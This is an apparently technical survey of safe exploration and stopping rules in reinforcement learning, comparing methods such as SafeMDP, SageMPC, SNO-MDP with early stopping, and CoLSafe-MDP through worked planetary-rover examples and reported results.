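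The test covers a single site, but each failure has a clear cause that would apply elsewhere. For example, the method without expanders took readings of uncertain ground that could not expand the area known to be safe. However, each iteration of SafeMDP is one reading, no matter how far the rover drives to take it. If the average drive took ten moves, 525 readings would require 5,250 moves, so a rover with only 525 time steps would map far less.

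### Uncertainty per step

Suppose the rover has 30 steps left and each reading takes one step. An expander with an uncertainty of 1.2 lies 15 steps away. A row of expanders, each with an uncertainty of 1.0, lies in the opposite direction, starting three steps from the rover and spaced three steps apart.

SafeMDP would choose the distant expander. The rover would finish that reading after 16 steps and have 14 left, too few to reach the row. Dividing uncertainty by the steps needed gives 1.2/16 = 0.075 for the distant expander and 1/4 = 0.25 for the nearest one. A rover that always picks the expander with the highest ratio moves along the row and takes seven readings in 28 steps.

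On smooth ground, seven readings don't provide seven times as much information as one, because each reading also reduces the uncertainty at the next site. If correlation falls with distance as in the row of five patches, an exact reading lowers the uncertainty from 1.0 to 0.68 at a site three steps away. The uncertainties at the seven sites when the rover arrives then add up to about 5.1 instead of 7. This total is only a rough measure of learning, but still more than four times the 1.2 from the distant site.

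Uncertainty per step has the same weakness as improvement per unit cost. Taking three readings in the row leaves the rover too little time to reach the distant site, which is a mistake if only that site could open the way to good samples. The rover should therefore divide the value of each reading by its total time, including the drive, and check whether a nearby reading would put a more valuable one out of reach.

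### Getting back in time

Some missions have to end at a base, perhaps because the rover must deliver its samples there. A target is then admissible only if

steps to the target + steps to measure + steps from the target to the base ≤ time left.

If the rover in the example starts at the base, the distant expander needs 15 + 1 + 15 = 31 steps, one more than the rover has, so the target is inadmissible no matter how valuable the reading would be. In the row, the rover can take four readings and return in 12 + 4 + 12 = 28 steps. A fifth reading would bring the total to 35. Having to return reduces the number of readings from seven to four.

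SafeMDP's test for a way back does not enforce this rule, because it accepts a return path of any length. The planner has to count steps along certified ground in the direction the rover will travel. If the rover can drive down a slope in three steps but needs 12 to go around it on the way back, a one-step reading at the bottom takes 16 steps including travel. Travel times may also be uncertain. If one move in ten fails because the wheels slip, 15 successful moves take 16.7 steps on average, so the plan needs some steps in reserve.

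The planner should repeat the check before every new target. In SafeMDP, the certified set never shrinks, so the rover's planned return path stays available, and new readings may reveal a shorter one.

If the rover may end its mission on any certified patch, the planner can leave out the return trip, but it still has to reserve time to use what the rover learns.

### Planning a whole route

Choosing one target at a time can miss a good group of targets. Suppose the distant expander is the first in a row of eight, spaced one step apart, and the other seven have an uncertainty of 1.0 each. A rover that doesn't have to return could read all eight in exactly 30 steps. If the readings were independent, this route would cover a total uncertainty of 8.2, compared with 7 for the nearby row. A rover that chose targets by uncertainty per step would still go to the nearby row, because that ratio includes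 only the next reading.

On smooth ground, however, the eight sites are so close together that their readings largely repeat each other. Each exact reading lowers the uncertainty at the next site to 0.44, so the total is only about 4.3, and the nearby row is better, with 5.1. A good plan has to account for both the length of the route and the overlap between its readings.

Informative path planning looks for such routes. *Efficient Online Learning and Adaptive Planning for Robotic Information Gathering* (2025) defines it as finding the path P that solves

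maximize I(P), subject to C(P) ≤ B,

where I(P) is the information collected along the path, C(P) is its cost and B is the budget, such as a maximum length or a battery charge. A Gaussian process is convenient here because, as *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026) points out, its uncertainty depends only on where the robot measures, once the model's settings are fixed. The planner can therefore calculate how much uncertainty a route would leave before the robot moves. It can't calculate in advance which patches the readings will certify, because that depends on the values the robot finds. A safe explorer should therefore replan as readings come in.

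*Multi-Step Gaussian Process Propagation for Adaptive Path Planning* (2026) notes that some earlier planners ignore how readings along the planned path would change the model, and that others have no travel budget. The paper's planner includes the effect of future readings in its predictions and revises the path as the robot moves.

Obstacles make it harder to find a good path. A planner can restrict the robot to a network of preselected locations, which makes it easier to find a good overall route but misses useful places in between. Or it can adjust a continuous path, which takes much more computation and may give a poor result if the initial path was poor. *Hierarchical Informative Path Planning via Graph Guidance and Trajectory Optimization* (Iskandar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The method plans a route on a network, divides the travel budget among the route's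 segments, then reshapes each segment into a smooth curve that avoids obstacles and stays within its share of the budget. On artificial maps and Arctic data, it left less uncertainty than either approach alone. It was up to 9 times faster than continuous methods that use gradients and up to 20 times faster than those that search by trial and error.

Inside a certified set, a planner of this kind would choose efficient routes for the readings. But like the Pandora's box index, it would not count the value of any area that the readings might add to the set, unless its designers added a term for that to I(P).

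### When the path is the measurement

In some systems, the agent can't separate traveling from measuring. The pressure in a fuel injection system, for example, depends on the current engine speed and the speeds just before it. To learn how the pressure responds, an engineer has to vary the inputs over time and record the pressure throughout. Each path through the possible inputs is then a measurement.

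*Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024) describes a method for such systems. The paper first appeared in 2018, and the 2024 version corrects a theorem and several plots. The method builds the path from ramps, along which the inputs change at a constant rate. Each ramp starts where the previous one ended, so the method only has to choose its endpoint. It uses one Gaussian process to predict the system's output and another to predict a safety value, and picks the most informative ramp among those that are safe with a probability above 1 − α.

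The method measures how informative a ramp is by computing the determinant of the covariance matrix for the points along it. This matrix describes how uncertain the output is at each point and how strongly the outputs at different points are correlated. For two points with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², which is 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9. Adding up the variances would give 2 in both cases. The determinant therefore gives higher scores to ramps whose points don't repeat the same information.

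A ramp counts as safe only if all its points are safe. To keep the total risk over N ramps below δ, Zimmer and colleagues limit the risk of each ramp to α = δ/N. For a total risk of 5% over 250 ramps, the limit is 0.02% per ramp.

They were much less strict in their test on a high-pressure injection system. The method began with 25 ramps near a point that an expert had chosen as safe, then planned 250 more, each with five points. In the main comparison, α was at least 0.5, so the method could choose a ramp that was as likely to be unsafe as safe. This was acceptable because the system interrupted any ramp that exceeded the pressure limit of 18 megapascals. A rover has no such cutoff when it starts to tip over, so it would need a far smaller α. In a simulation with two inputs, the method learned the system and mapped its safe region faster than a rule that picked safe ramps at random.

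Under the corrected theorem, the average uncertainty shrinks toward zero as the number of ramps grows, but the proof compares each ramp only with others that start at the same point. The method picks the best ramp from where the system is now, without considering whether a less informative ramp would end at a better starting point for the next one.

### Robots that can't stop on the spot

SafeMDP's rover moves from square to square and can stop on any of them. A car needs room to brake and turn, so certifying a position as safe is of little use if the car arrives too fast to avoid an obstacle just beyond it. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) developed SageMPC for such robots in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*. SageMPC starts with a model of how the robot moves but has to learn where the robot can safely go.

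SageMPC accepts any certified place where the confidence interval is at least ε wide. Prajapat and colleagues call the older requirement, heading for the most uncertain place, unnecessarily restrictive for a robot that has to travel. In the 30-step example, an ε of 1.0 would allow the rover to choose the nearby row, which it could not choose under SafeMDP's rule.

The relaxed rule still guarantees that exploration ends. Each reading taken where the interval is at least ε wide provides at least a fixed amount of information, but the total information available about a smooth function grows more slowly than the number of readings. So after at most n* readings, the interval is narrower than ε at every certified place the robot can visit and leave safely.

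SageMPC also limits the time for each reading. Every plan has to take the robot to the measurement and back to a known safe set within a fixed trip time. The robot may also need some transfer time to reach the start of its next trip, so

total exploration time ≤ n* × (trip time + transfer time).

With 50 readings, a trip time of 20 steps and a transfer time of ten, the limit would be 1,500 steps. Unlike a limit on readings alone, this limit can be compared directly with a deadline. But it is a worst-case limit, so if a rover has 100 steps left, it shows only that the rover might not finish.

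The robot rarely uses its return path. After each reading, SageMPC plans the next trip from the robot's current position, and that plan must also end in the safe set. If no sufficiently uncertain place is within reach, the robot returns and looks for one from there. In the 30-step example, a rover that went back to base after every reading could take only two readings in the nearby row, using 7 + 13 = 20 steps. It can take four if it continues along the row and returns once.

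The safe set can include more than a single base. For a car, it can include every certified position where the car stands still, so the "return" may just be braking to a stop. This makes the plans much shorter. A mission that must end at a particular place also needs the deadline rule.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageMPC on a simulated wheeled robot in ten random environments, with four runs in each. Both SageMPC and a version that returned after every reading explored all the ground they could safely reach, to the chosen accuracy, but SageMPC finished sooner. SageMPC was faster still when it used the constant L to enlarge the certified set and took readings only near that set's edge.

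They also ran SageMPC on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among unknown obstacles. Like GoOSE, this version explores only what it needs for its goal. When a large obstacle blocked the way, the car had to explore almost the whole area and took 146 readings. When the goal was unsafe, the car stopped at the closest place it could safely reach, without exploring the whole area. The car broke no safety limits in these runs, and planning a trip never took longer than 0.26 seconds.

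The guarantee of full exploration does not hold for every machine. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can turn in only one direction. The pendulum would have to move close to an obstacle to learn about it, but by then it could no longer turn back.

### Learning how the robot moves

SageMPC assumes that the robot can reach the place where it wants to measure. If the robot doesn't know how it will respond to its controls, it may miss that place. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. The robot knows the limits it must stay within, such as the edges of a track, but has to learn its dynamics, the rule for how its state changes after each action.

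The method keeps a set of all the dynamics that fit the data so far. It looks for a plan that stays within the limits and ends in the safe set under every one of them. The plan must also reach a state where the dynamics are still very uncertain under at least one of them. If the robot stays close to the predicted path when it carries out the plan, it gets data from that uncertain state. If it ends up far from the path, it may not reach that state, but the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the robot has collected useful data there.

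The robot can take several readings on a single trip because it keeps data from every sufficiently uncertain state it passes through. The limit on total exploration time is the maximum number of trips multiplied by the length of a trip. Unlike SOOPER, the method needs no resets.

A version called SageDynX also seeks reward and learns the dynamics only as far as its task requires. Prajapat and colleagues compared it with a method that learned nothing new and with one that explored first and pursued the task afterwards. They used each method to fly a simulated drone along a heart-shaped path in wind and to drive a simulated car around a track, and measured the total distance over time from a robot that knew its dynamics perfectly. In both tasks, SageDynX's total was about a tenth of the other methods' totals, averaged over ten runs. One reason is that the two-stage method spent the first 500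 steps exploring with the drone and the first 1,000 with the car, so it would never have started the drone's task in a 500-step mission.

Neither robot broke a safety limit, but the experiments did not fully follow the theory. The planner checked each plan against 15 sampled versions of the dynamics and omitted the extra safety margin that the proof requires for a finite sample. Prajapat and colleagues note that their worst-case treatment of noise may be too cautious and that their guarantee on reward covers only a limited number of steps ahead.

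The analysis also becomes much weaker for long plans if the robot's motion magnifies small errors. If each step magnifies an error by 10%, the error grows about 19-fold over the 31 steps the planner looked ahead in these experiments. The robot can then explore very little if its plan has to be safe for every possible error.

### How far ahead to plan

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) measured how the length of a plan affects exploration. They simulated an upright pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it back once it leaned too far. Their planner had a model that underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, and 25 readings from a small region where a backup controller could keep the pendulum upright. Every plan had to end in that region, even after allowing for errors in the model.

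They compared plans of one to five steps. In the first experiment, they could place the pendulum in any state before each reading, so only the way back mattered. Shorter plans provided more information at first because prediction errors had little time to build up. But with one-step plans, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe region, and learning soon leveled off. Longer plans were too cautious to provide much information early on, but they overtook the shorter ones as the model improved. Four steps worked best overall. With five steps, the final state was so uncertain that the planner rejected many useful paths.

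The results were similar when the pendulum ran for 200 steps without resets. Four-step plans again gave the most information, and five-step plans gave slightly less. Koller and colleagues also tried planning two paths at once: a short, cautious path back to the safe region, and a five-step path chosen to gain information, with less strict predictions. Both paths had to begin with the same action, so the pendulum could always switch to the cautious one afterwards. This improved exploration at every plan length except one step.

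The best length depends on the system, so four steps for a pendulum is little guide to the best length for a rover. Koller and colleagues suggest starting with short plans and lengthening them when learning levels off. A rover that has to return to base would also need to shorten its trips towards the end of its mission. With 15 steps left, it could go no more than seven steps from the base if it is to take a reading and return, even though its model may be good enough for a 20-step trip.

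## Deciding when to stop exploring for safety

A rover that measures the edge of its certified set until the mission ends will have found a lot of safe ground but have no time to use it. It needs a stopping rule, a condition for ending exploration and acting only on what it has learned. The usual rule is to stop once the safety function is known to a chosen accuracy. Later rules also depend on reward, but not on the time left, so the designer of a short mission has to add that.

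### Exploring to a fixed accuracy

SafeMDP stops when it has no expanders left, or when the confidence interval at every expander is at most ε wide, where ε is a tolerance the designer chooses. Once the intervals are this narrow, further readings at an expander can raise its lower bound by at most ε, so the only new states they could show to be safe are those close to the safety threshold.

The tolerance therefore determines which safe ground the rover may miss. In the Mars experiment by Turchetta and colleagues, the safety value was the height difference between neighboring one-meter squares, the threshold corresponded to a slope of 25°, and the tolerance was 0.15 meters. The guarantee of full exploration covers only moves that clear the threshold by at least the tolerance, which here means climbs of about 17.5° or less, though SafeMDP may certify steeper moves too.

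With a smaller tolerance, the rover finds more safe ground but needs many more readings. At an isolated patch, the interval after n readings is about 2√β · σ/√n wide, where σ is the sensor noise. With σ = 0.075 and β = 2, as in the experiment, two readings narrow it to 0.15, eight to 0.075 and 32 to 0.0375. On smooth ground, a reading at one patch also improves the estimates for its neighbors, so the rover needs fewer readings per patch, but halving the tolerance still takes roughly four times as many. A designer who is short of time can loosen the tolerance until exploration fits the mission. But the rover then misses safe ground near the threshold everywhere, even where the best samples are, and still spends readings on easy ground that it will never use.

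Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) add a second condition in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*. Like SafeOpt, their CoLSafe algorithm searches for the best controller settings. It stops when the certified set did not grow in the last round and the intervals are narrow enough at every expander and every setting that could still be the best. A pause in growth would be unreliable on its own, because the agent may need several readings before it can certify anything new. On the hillside that needs two clear readings, a rover that checked only for growth would stop after the first.

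### A bound of two trillion measurements

Turchetta and colleagues proved that SafeMDP finishes after a finite number of measurements. The limit t* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

t* ≥ C · N · β · Γ / ε².

The terms are:

- N, the number of states that the rover could safely reach if it knew the safety function exactly
- Γ, the most information that t* readings could provide about the safety function, which is smaller for smoother ground
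- β, which sets the width of the confidence intervals and equals 2B + 300 · Γ · ln³(t/δ), where B limits how large and irregular the safety function can be (its "RKHS norm"), t is the number of readings so far and δ is the permitted chance of failure
- C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²), which increases with sensor noise

If the certified set stays the same for C·β·Γ/ε² readings, every expander's interval must be narrower than ε by the end of them. If the rover could still certify more ground at that accuracy, it must have certified at least one new state by then. It can do this at most N times, so the proof bounds the total number of readings by N·C·β·Γ/ε².

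Suppose the noise is 0.075, the tolerance is 0.15, N = 4,000, Γ = 5, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, with t = 1,000 in the formula for β. Then C is about 1.54 and β is about 1.46 million. Each new state may take 500 million readings, and the whole map may take 2 trillion, or about 63,000 years at one reading per second. In the experiment, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 readings.

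Even 2 trillion is too low, because β grows with the number of readings. If t in the formula for β is t*, the limit rises to about 89 trillion, and Γ would grow as well.

Most of this comes from β. A value of 1.46 million makes the confidence interval extend about 1,200 standard deviations to each side, compared with 1.4 in the experiment. An isolated patch would then need 1.46 million readings to reach the tolerance instead of two. Wachi and Sui use a tighter confidence bound, which Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017:

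β = B + σ√(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

With the same numbers, β is about 1.3 and the limit falls to about 1.8 million readings. Wachi and Sui also count the moves between readings by multiplying this limit by the length of the longest trip the rover might need. If that trip is 100 steps, the limit is about 180 million steps.

The ground and the rover are the same in both calculations, so the limit cannot be used to predict how long exploration will take. It does establish that exploration ends, and that with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover will have certified all the ground it can reach at accuracy ε by that limit without entering an unsafe state. This guarantee holds for any map that fits the assumptions, including one where the rover has to certify 4,000 patches one after another. But it requires the β in the theorem, so it does not cover the experiment, where β was fixed at 2.

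The formula also shows roughly which requirements raise the limit most. Halving the tolerance multiplies the limit by four, and doubling the safe area at least doubles it. Even with the older β, reducing the permitted chance of failure by a factor of ten less than doubles the limit. Simulating the mission on many terrains drawn from the model is a better way than the formula to find out whether exploration will fit into 500 steps.

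### Stopping when the best plan stays inside

During the safety phase of SNO-MDP, the rover drives to the most uncertain expander and records both safety and reward on the way. Afterwards it stays in the certified set and plans as if each patch's reward were at the top of its interval, so it tries patches whose reward may be high.

To end the safety phase sooner than a tolerance rule would, Wachi and Sui added a test called ES2, short for Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety. After each reading, the agent runs the test as follows:

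1. It treats the whole optimistic safe set as safe.
2. It gives every uncertain state the highest reward that its data allow, and every certified state the lowest.
3. It computes the best plan under these assumptions.
4. If that plan never leads out of the certified set, whichever certified state the agent starts from, the agent stops exploring for safety.

These assumptions favor uncertain ground as much as the data allow. ES2 stops exploring only if the best plan still stays inside. In that case, the rover would find nothing better outside, provided that the true values lie within their intervals. Continuing to explore when the test recommends it may still be a mistake, however, because ES2 assumes that certifying the uncertain ground takes no time.

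The test can also prolong exploration because of places the rover will never revisit. If the best plan from a remote certified corner crosses the edge of the certified region, the rover keeps exploring.

Wachi and Sui proved that SNO-MDP with ES2 is still nearly optimal after it stops exploring for safety. Part of the shortfall their theorem allows depends on how well the agent knows the rewards. This part is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps before the agent stops exploring for safety, so stopping after a quarter as many steps about doubles it. The guarantee is therefore weakest when ES2 saves the most time, although the agent keeps learning about rewards afterwards.

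Suppose the rover stands on patch A, which is certified safe and gives a reward of 2 per step. The neighboring patch B gives a reward of 5 per step and has a 50% chance of being safe. The rover knows both rewards and discounts the future by γ = 0.9. Staying on A is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and staying on B would be worth 50 if B is safe. ES2 continues exploring because 50 is greater than 20. It would do the same if B had a 1% chance of being safe, as long as the data had not ruled out that B is safe.

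### Weighting ground by its chance of being safe

A more practical version, P-ES2, takes this chance into account. It adds an imaginary dead end to the map, where the agent earns nothing and can never leave. Whenever the agent moves onto a patch or stays there, it goes to the dead end with a probability equal to the chance that the patch is unsafe. The agent computes its best plan on this map and stops exploring if the plan stays in the certified set.

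In the example, the best plan that uses B visits it once and then returns to A. It is worth

0.5 × (5 + 0.9 × 20) = 11.5,

which is less than the 20 from staying on A, so P-ES2 stops. Staying on B for good would be worth only about 4.5, because the agent would face the 50% risk again at every step.

In reality, B is either safe or unsafe, and this doesn't change between steps. If P-ES2 applied the 50% only once, B would be worth 0.5 × 50 = 25, and the rover would continue exploring. Even 25 is too low, because a rover that measures B from safe ground and finds it unsafe still earns 20 by staying on A. If the measurement took no time, exploring would be worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 35.

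For P-ES2 to continue exploring, the probability p that B is safe would have to satisfy p(5 + 0.9 × 20) > 20, which means p > 87%. With γ = 0.99, staying on A is worth 200, and p would have to exceed 98.5%. So P-ES2 explores less when the agent cares more about the future, although that is when better ground is worth the most. This happens because the agent loses its whole future in the dead end, and that future is worth more with less discounting. This caution would make sense for a rover about to drive onto B, but not for one deciding whether to measure B from A.

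P-ES2 also has no guarantee of near-optimal reward. Neither test affects safety, since the rover only ever enters certified ground.

### Results on Martian terrain

Wachi and Sui compared the methods on a grid of 40 by 30 states made from Martian elevation data. Slopes above 25° were unsafe, the rewards were random but smooth, and γ was 0.9. The table gives each method's reward as a share of what a rover with full knowledge of the map earned.

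| Method | Share of reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES2 | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES2 | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. Early stopping raised SNO-MDP's reward by more than half, and a difference that large probably isn't due to chance. The difference between ES2 and P-ES2 is small and comes from a single map, so it is weak evidence about which test is better. With γ = 0.9, rewards more than about 20 steps away hardly count, so a rover also loses less reward by stopping too early.

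SafeExpOpt-MDP, which accounts for the possible gain from uncertain states at every step, did better than SNO-MDP without early stopping. But it can explore too little. On random 20 by 20 grids with γ = 0.99, it sometimes stayed in a mediocre area because it had not certified enough states to reach a better one. SNO-MDP reached the best possible reward on these grids once it had finished exploring, and did so sooner with P-ES2 than with ES2. Wachi and colleagues did not prove how quickly SafeExpOpt-MDP approaches its final performance and listed this as future work.

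### Adding the time left

Suppose the rover has a fixed number of steps left, with no discounting, and needs six steps to find out whether B is safe. It earns no reward during those steps. By the break-even formula from the scanning example, exploring is worthwhile only if more than 6 × (1 + 2/(0.5 × 3)) = 14 steps are left. ES2 and P-ES2 don't take the number of steps left into account, so suppose ES2 still always explores and P-ES2 still never does.

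| Steps left | Stay on A | Explore first | Loss with ES2 | Loss with P-ES2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 14 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 49 | 0 | 9 |
| 100 | 200 | 329 | 0 | 129 |

ES2 does badly near the end of a mission and P-ES2 near the beginning.

As with SafeExpOpt-MDP's gap, the optimistic value can still serve as an upper bound if the rover assumes B is safe but subtracts the six steps needed to certify it. With T steps left, exploring then earns at most 5(T − 6), while staying earns 2T. When ten or fewer steps are left, exploring earns no more than staying, so the rover should stop however likely B is to be safe. That probability matters only when more than ten steps are left.

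The time needed to certify B also matters with discounting. With γ = 0.9, six steps of exploring reduce the value of 35 to 0.9⁶ × 35 = 18.6, which is less than the 20 from staying. If certifying B took five steps, exploring would be worth 20.7. P-ES2 stops in both cases because its decision doesn't depend on the number of steps, so it is right when certifying B takes six steps but wrong when it takes five.

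The rover should repeat the calculation as it explores, counting only the steps it still needs. Suppose it starts with 15 steps left. After three steps of surveying, it has 12 left and needs three more to finish. If B still has a 50% chance of being safe, the break-even point is now 3 × (1 + 2/1.5) = 7 steps, so the rover should continue. A rover that hadn't started the survey shouldn't begin it with 12 steps left. A rule that ends all exploration when 14 steps remain would make the rover abandon the survey after one step and gain nothing. But if the early readings reduce B's chance of being safe to 10%, the break-even point rises to 23 steps, and the rover should stop surveying.

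Cost-aware stopping in Bayesian optimization similarly compares the gain from a measurement with its cost, but there the gain doesn't shrink as a deadline approaches.

### Exploring longer with less computing

Murali and colleagues returned to the tolerance rule in CoLSafe-MDP, which extends CoLSafe to agents that have to travel between states and has no early stopping test. Its weighted average, called the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, uses all readings within a distance λ of a patch. With high probability, the error is at most

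Lλ + a noise term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n,

where n is the number of readings within that distance. Lλ is there because a reading taken λ away may differ from the true value by that much, and more readings don't reduce it.

The estimator is fast because the rover stores only three running totals for each patch: the sum of the weights, the sum of the squared weights and the weighted sum of the readings. A new reading changes the totals only for patches within λ of it, so the time an update takes doesn't depend on the number of earlier readings.

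CoLSafe-MDP stops exploring when the interval at every certified state is at most 2b wide, where b is a tolerance larger than Lλ. This is stricter than SafeMDP's rule, which applies only to expanders. In the experiments, L was 0.08 and λ was 1, so no interval could become narrower than 0.16. Safety was minus the tangent of the slope, and slopes above 29° were unsafe. On evenly sloping ground, the rover therefore could not certify a slope steeper than about 25.4°, however many readings it took.

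Murali and colleagues proved that exploration ends after at most D × N × n_b steps. D is the length of the shortest path between the two certified states that are farthest apart, N is the number of states on the map, and n_b is the number of nearby readings that bring the error below b. With b = 0.1, a grid of 40 by 40 states, and their settings for noise and confidence, n_b is 109. If D is 78, the distance between opposite corners of an open grid, the limit is about 13.6 million steps. The true number should be much lower, since each reading also informs the estimates for nearby states.

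They compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP using ES2 on Martian terrain, a sixth of which was unsafe.

| Result | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward while exploring | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| Mean reward afterwards | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time while exploring | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time afterwards | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

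Here the rover that explored more earned more reward, the opposite of what Wachi and Sui found. One reason may be that they counted reward over the whole run, including exploration, while this table separates the two phases. A method that explores for a long time looks better when the reward it earns afterward is measured separately.

Exploring also sacrificed little reward in this test. CoLSafe-MDP's rover earned 0.561 per step while it explored, almost as much as the 0.567 that SNO-MDP's rover earned after it had stopped. At these rates, 1,000 more steps of exploration would lose only about 6 units of reward, which the rover would recover within 15 steps of finishing. A rover that earns nothing while it measures, as in the example with A and B, would take far longer to recover its losses. If the mission ended before exploration did, the rover would never earn the higher reward.

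This comparison doesn't show that ES2 generally stops too early. A 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 states, so the rover can't have certified 1,979, and the claim that it certified nearly three times as many as SNO-MDP is doubtful. Murali and colleagues also had to change SNO-MDP's settings to get it to work, and with the new settings it broke the safety limit once. On random 20 by 20 grids, the two methods found about equally good rewards.

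The difference in computing time is more convincing because it follows from how the two estimators work. On the random grids, CoLSafe-MDP's computing time hardly changed between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply. However, CoLSafe-MDP needs more iterations.

### Starting again when the plan changes

Once SNO-MDP switches from exploring to collecting, it doesn't go back. With ES2 this does little harm, because the test already accounts for the worst rewards inside the certified set and the best ones outside. P-ES2 may stop while B is still promising, so a rover that uses it could benefit from exploring again later.

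*Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) describes an agent that can switch between collecting reward and exploring for safety. It collects reward as long as its plan stays within the region it knows to be safe, and explores for safety only when the plan would leave that region. In the worst case, this exploration continues until the agent has covered the entire safe region it can reach. The agent's policy is provably close to optimal after enough steps, but there is no proof that its predicted safe region approaches the true one.

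Agents that must also learn how they move need a different stopping test, because they can't list the uncertain patches they might visit. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each exploratory policy must be safe and must also lead the agent to at least a set amount of uncertainty about its motion. When no policy meets both conditions, the agent stops exploring. By then its model is accurate enough for all policies known to be safe that the agent can choose one that is nearly optimal among those it can safely reach.

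*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also proves that exploration ends after a limited number of rounds. By then, for each policy that is truly safe by a small margin and safely reachable, the agent has a certified counterpart that may take slightly longer. The extra steps hardly matter in a long mission, but a rover that must return to its base in exactly 15 steps may not have time for them.

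None of these three methods checks whether the agent has time to benefit from what it learns. If a rover's plan switches to B with 12 steps left, an agent that explores whenever its plan requires it would begin the six-step survey and expect to earn 21 units of reward, compared with 24 if it stayed on A.

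## Deciding at each step whether to observe the state

The rovers in the earlier examples always knew their positions, but in practice a rover's wheels slip, its position estimate drifts, and correcting the estimate takes time and energy. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* lists planetary and deep-sea robots, medicine and materials design among the applications where measuring the current state can be expensive. An agent in these applications has to decide at every step whether to measure the state before acting.

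### Two reasons to look

An agent can observe the state to learn how its environment works or to find out which state it is in now. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2022), in *The Value of Measuring in Q-learning for Markov Decision Processes*, use a separate test for each purpose. Their agent observes the state if it has seen the result of its planned action ten times or fewer, because it can't yet predict the result well. It also observes if knowing the next state would improve its next action by more than the observation costs.

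An agent has less left to learn as its observations accumulate. A rover that has measured its wheel slip on sand a hundred times will learn little from the next hundred measurements. But it can't tell from the average slip how far it slipped on its last drive, so it may still have to check its position. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* that an agent that is penalized for observing its rewards will eventually stop observing them, once its estimates are accurate. If the penalty is instead for observing a randomly changing state, the agent may have to keep observing even if its model of the world is perfect.

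### Paying to see rewards

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Krueger, Evans and colleagues study an agent that earns rewards but sees them only if it pays. They first presented the problem in 2016. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward is the patient's outcome, and the agent may need an expensive test to see it.

In the simplest version, the agent picks one of several options in each round, for a known number of rounds. Each option has a fixed but unknown average reward. The best plan is to observe the reward in every round up to some point and never after that. If an observation isn't worth its cost now, it won't be worth it later, because the agent will know no more than it does now and will have fewer rounds in which to use the result.

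A myopic rule stops observing rewards too soon, just as it never started testing the hillside that needed two clear readings. Krueger and colleagues instead have the agent estimate how many rewards in a row it would have to see before it changed its mind. The agent observes only if seeing them all would cost less than it expects to lose by committing to its current favorite for the remaining rounds. Suppose it would need eight observations at a cost of 2 each, and committing now would lose an expected 0.02 per round. The observations would cost 16 in total, so they are worthwhile only if more than 800 rounds remain. In tests, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it coped better with different costs.

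Paying to observe rewards also increases an agent's worst-case loss. An ordinary agent loses little by trying an option that is nearly as good as the best one, but a paying agent is charged the full fee for each observation, however close the options are. Over n rounds, its worst-case loss grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of √n. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 464 compared with 100, ignoring constant factors.

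When the agent also moves between states, Krueger and colleagues suggest paying for the reward of an action a in a state s about

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c

times, where E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the value per episode of knowing that reward exactly, c is the cost of a look and k is a tuning factor. With half as many episodes left, the agent pays half as often. The formula leaves out the cost of getting to the state.

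Many rewards are not worth observing because they can't affect the agent's decisions. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) describe a test environment where a single corridor ends in a fork. The agent should observe the rewards only for the two states at the end, since it passes through the others whatever it decides. They also describe the opposite case, where the routes divide early and every reward affects the choice.

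Sometimes the agent can't observe whenever it wants, even at a cost. For example, a rover that gets its scores from scientists on Earth sees them only while it has radio contact. Monitored Markov decision processes model such cases by splitting the world into an environment, which produces rewards, and a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees them. The monitor can have its own states, actions and costs. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a task "hopeless" if its rewards are never observable. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves, after which the agent has the same task but no longer sees its rewards.

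In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin farther away. It sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that turns on monitoring, which lowers its reward. An agent that assumes the best about everything it hasn't seen values both coins equally, so it takes the nearer one. It never presses the button and never learns that the other coin is worth more. Optimism works when trying something reveals its reward, but here the agent also has to press the button, which it knows is wasteful in itself.

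### Paying to see the state

Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, set out the corresponding problem for states. At each step the agent chooses an action and whether to observe the state. An observation reveals the whole state without error and doesn't change it. If the agent doesn't observe, it sees nothing and has to act on its belief, the probability it assigns to each state. The horizon is finite, and the agent's payoff is its reward minus the cost of its observations.

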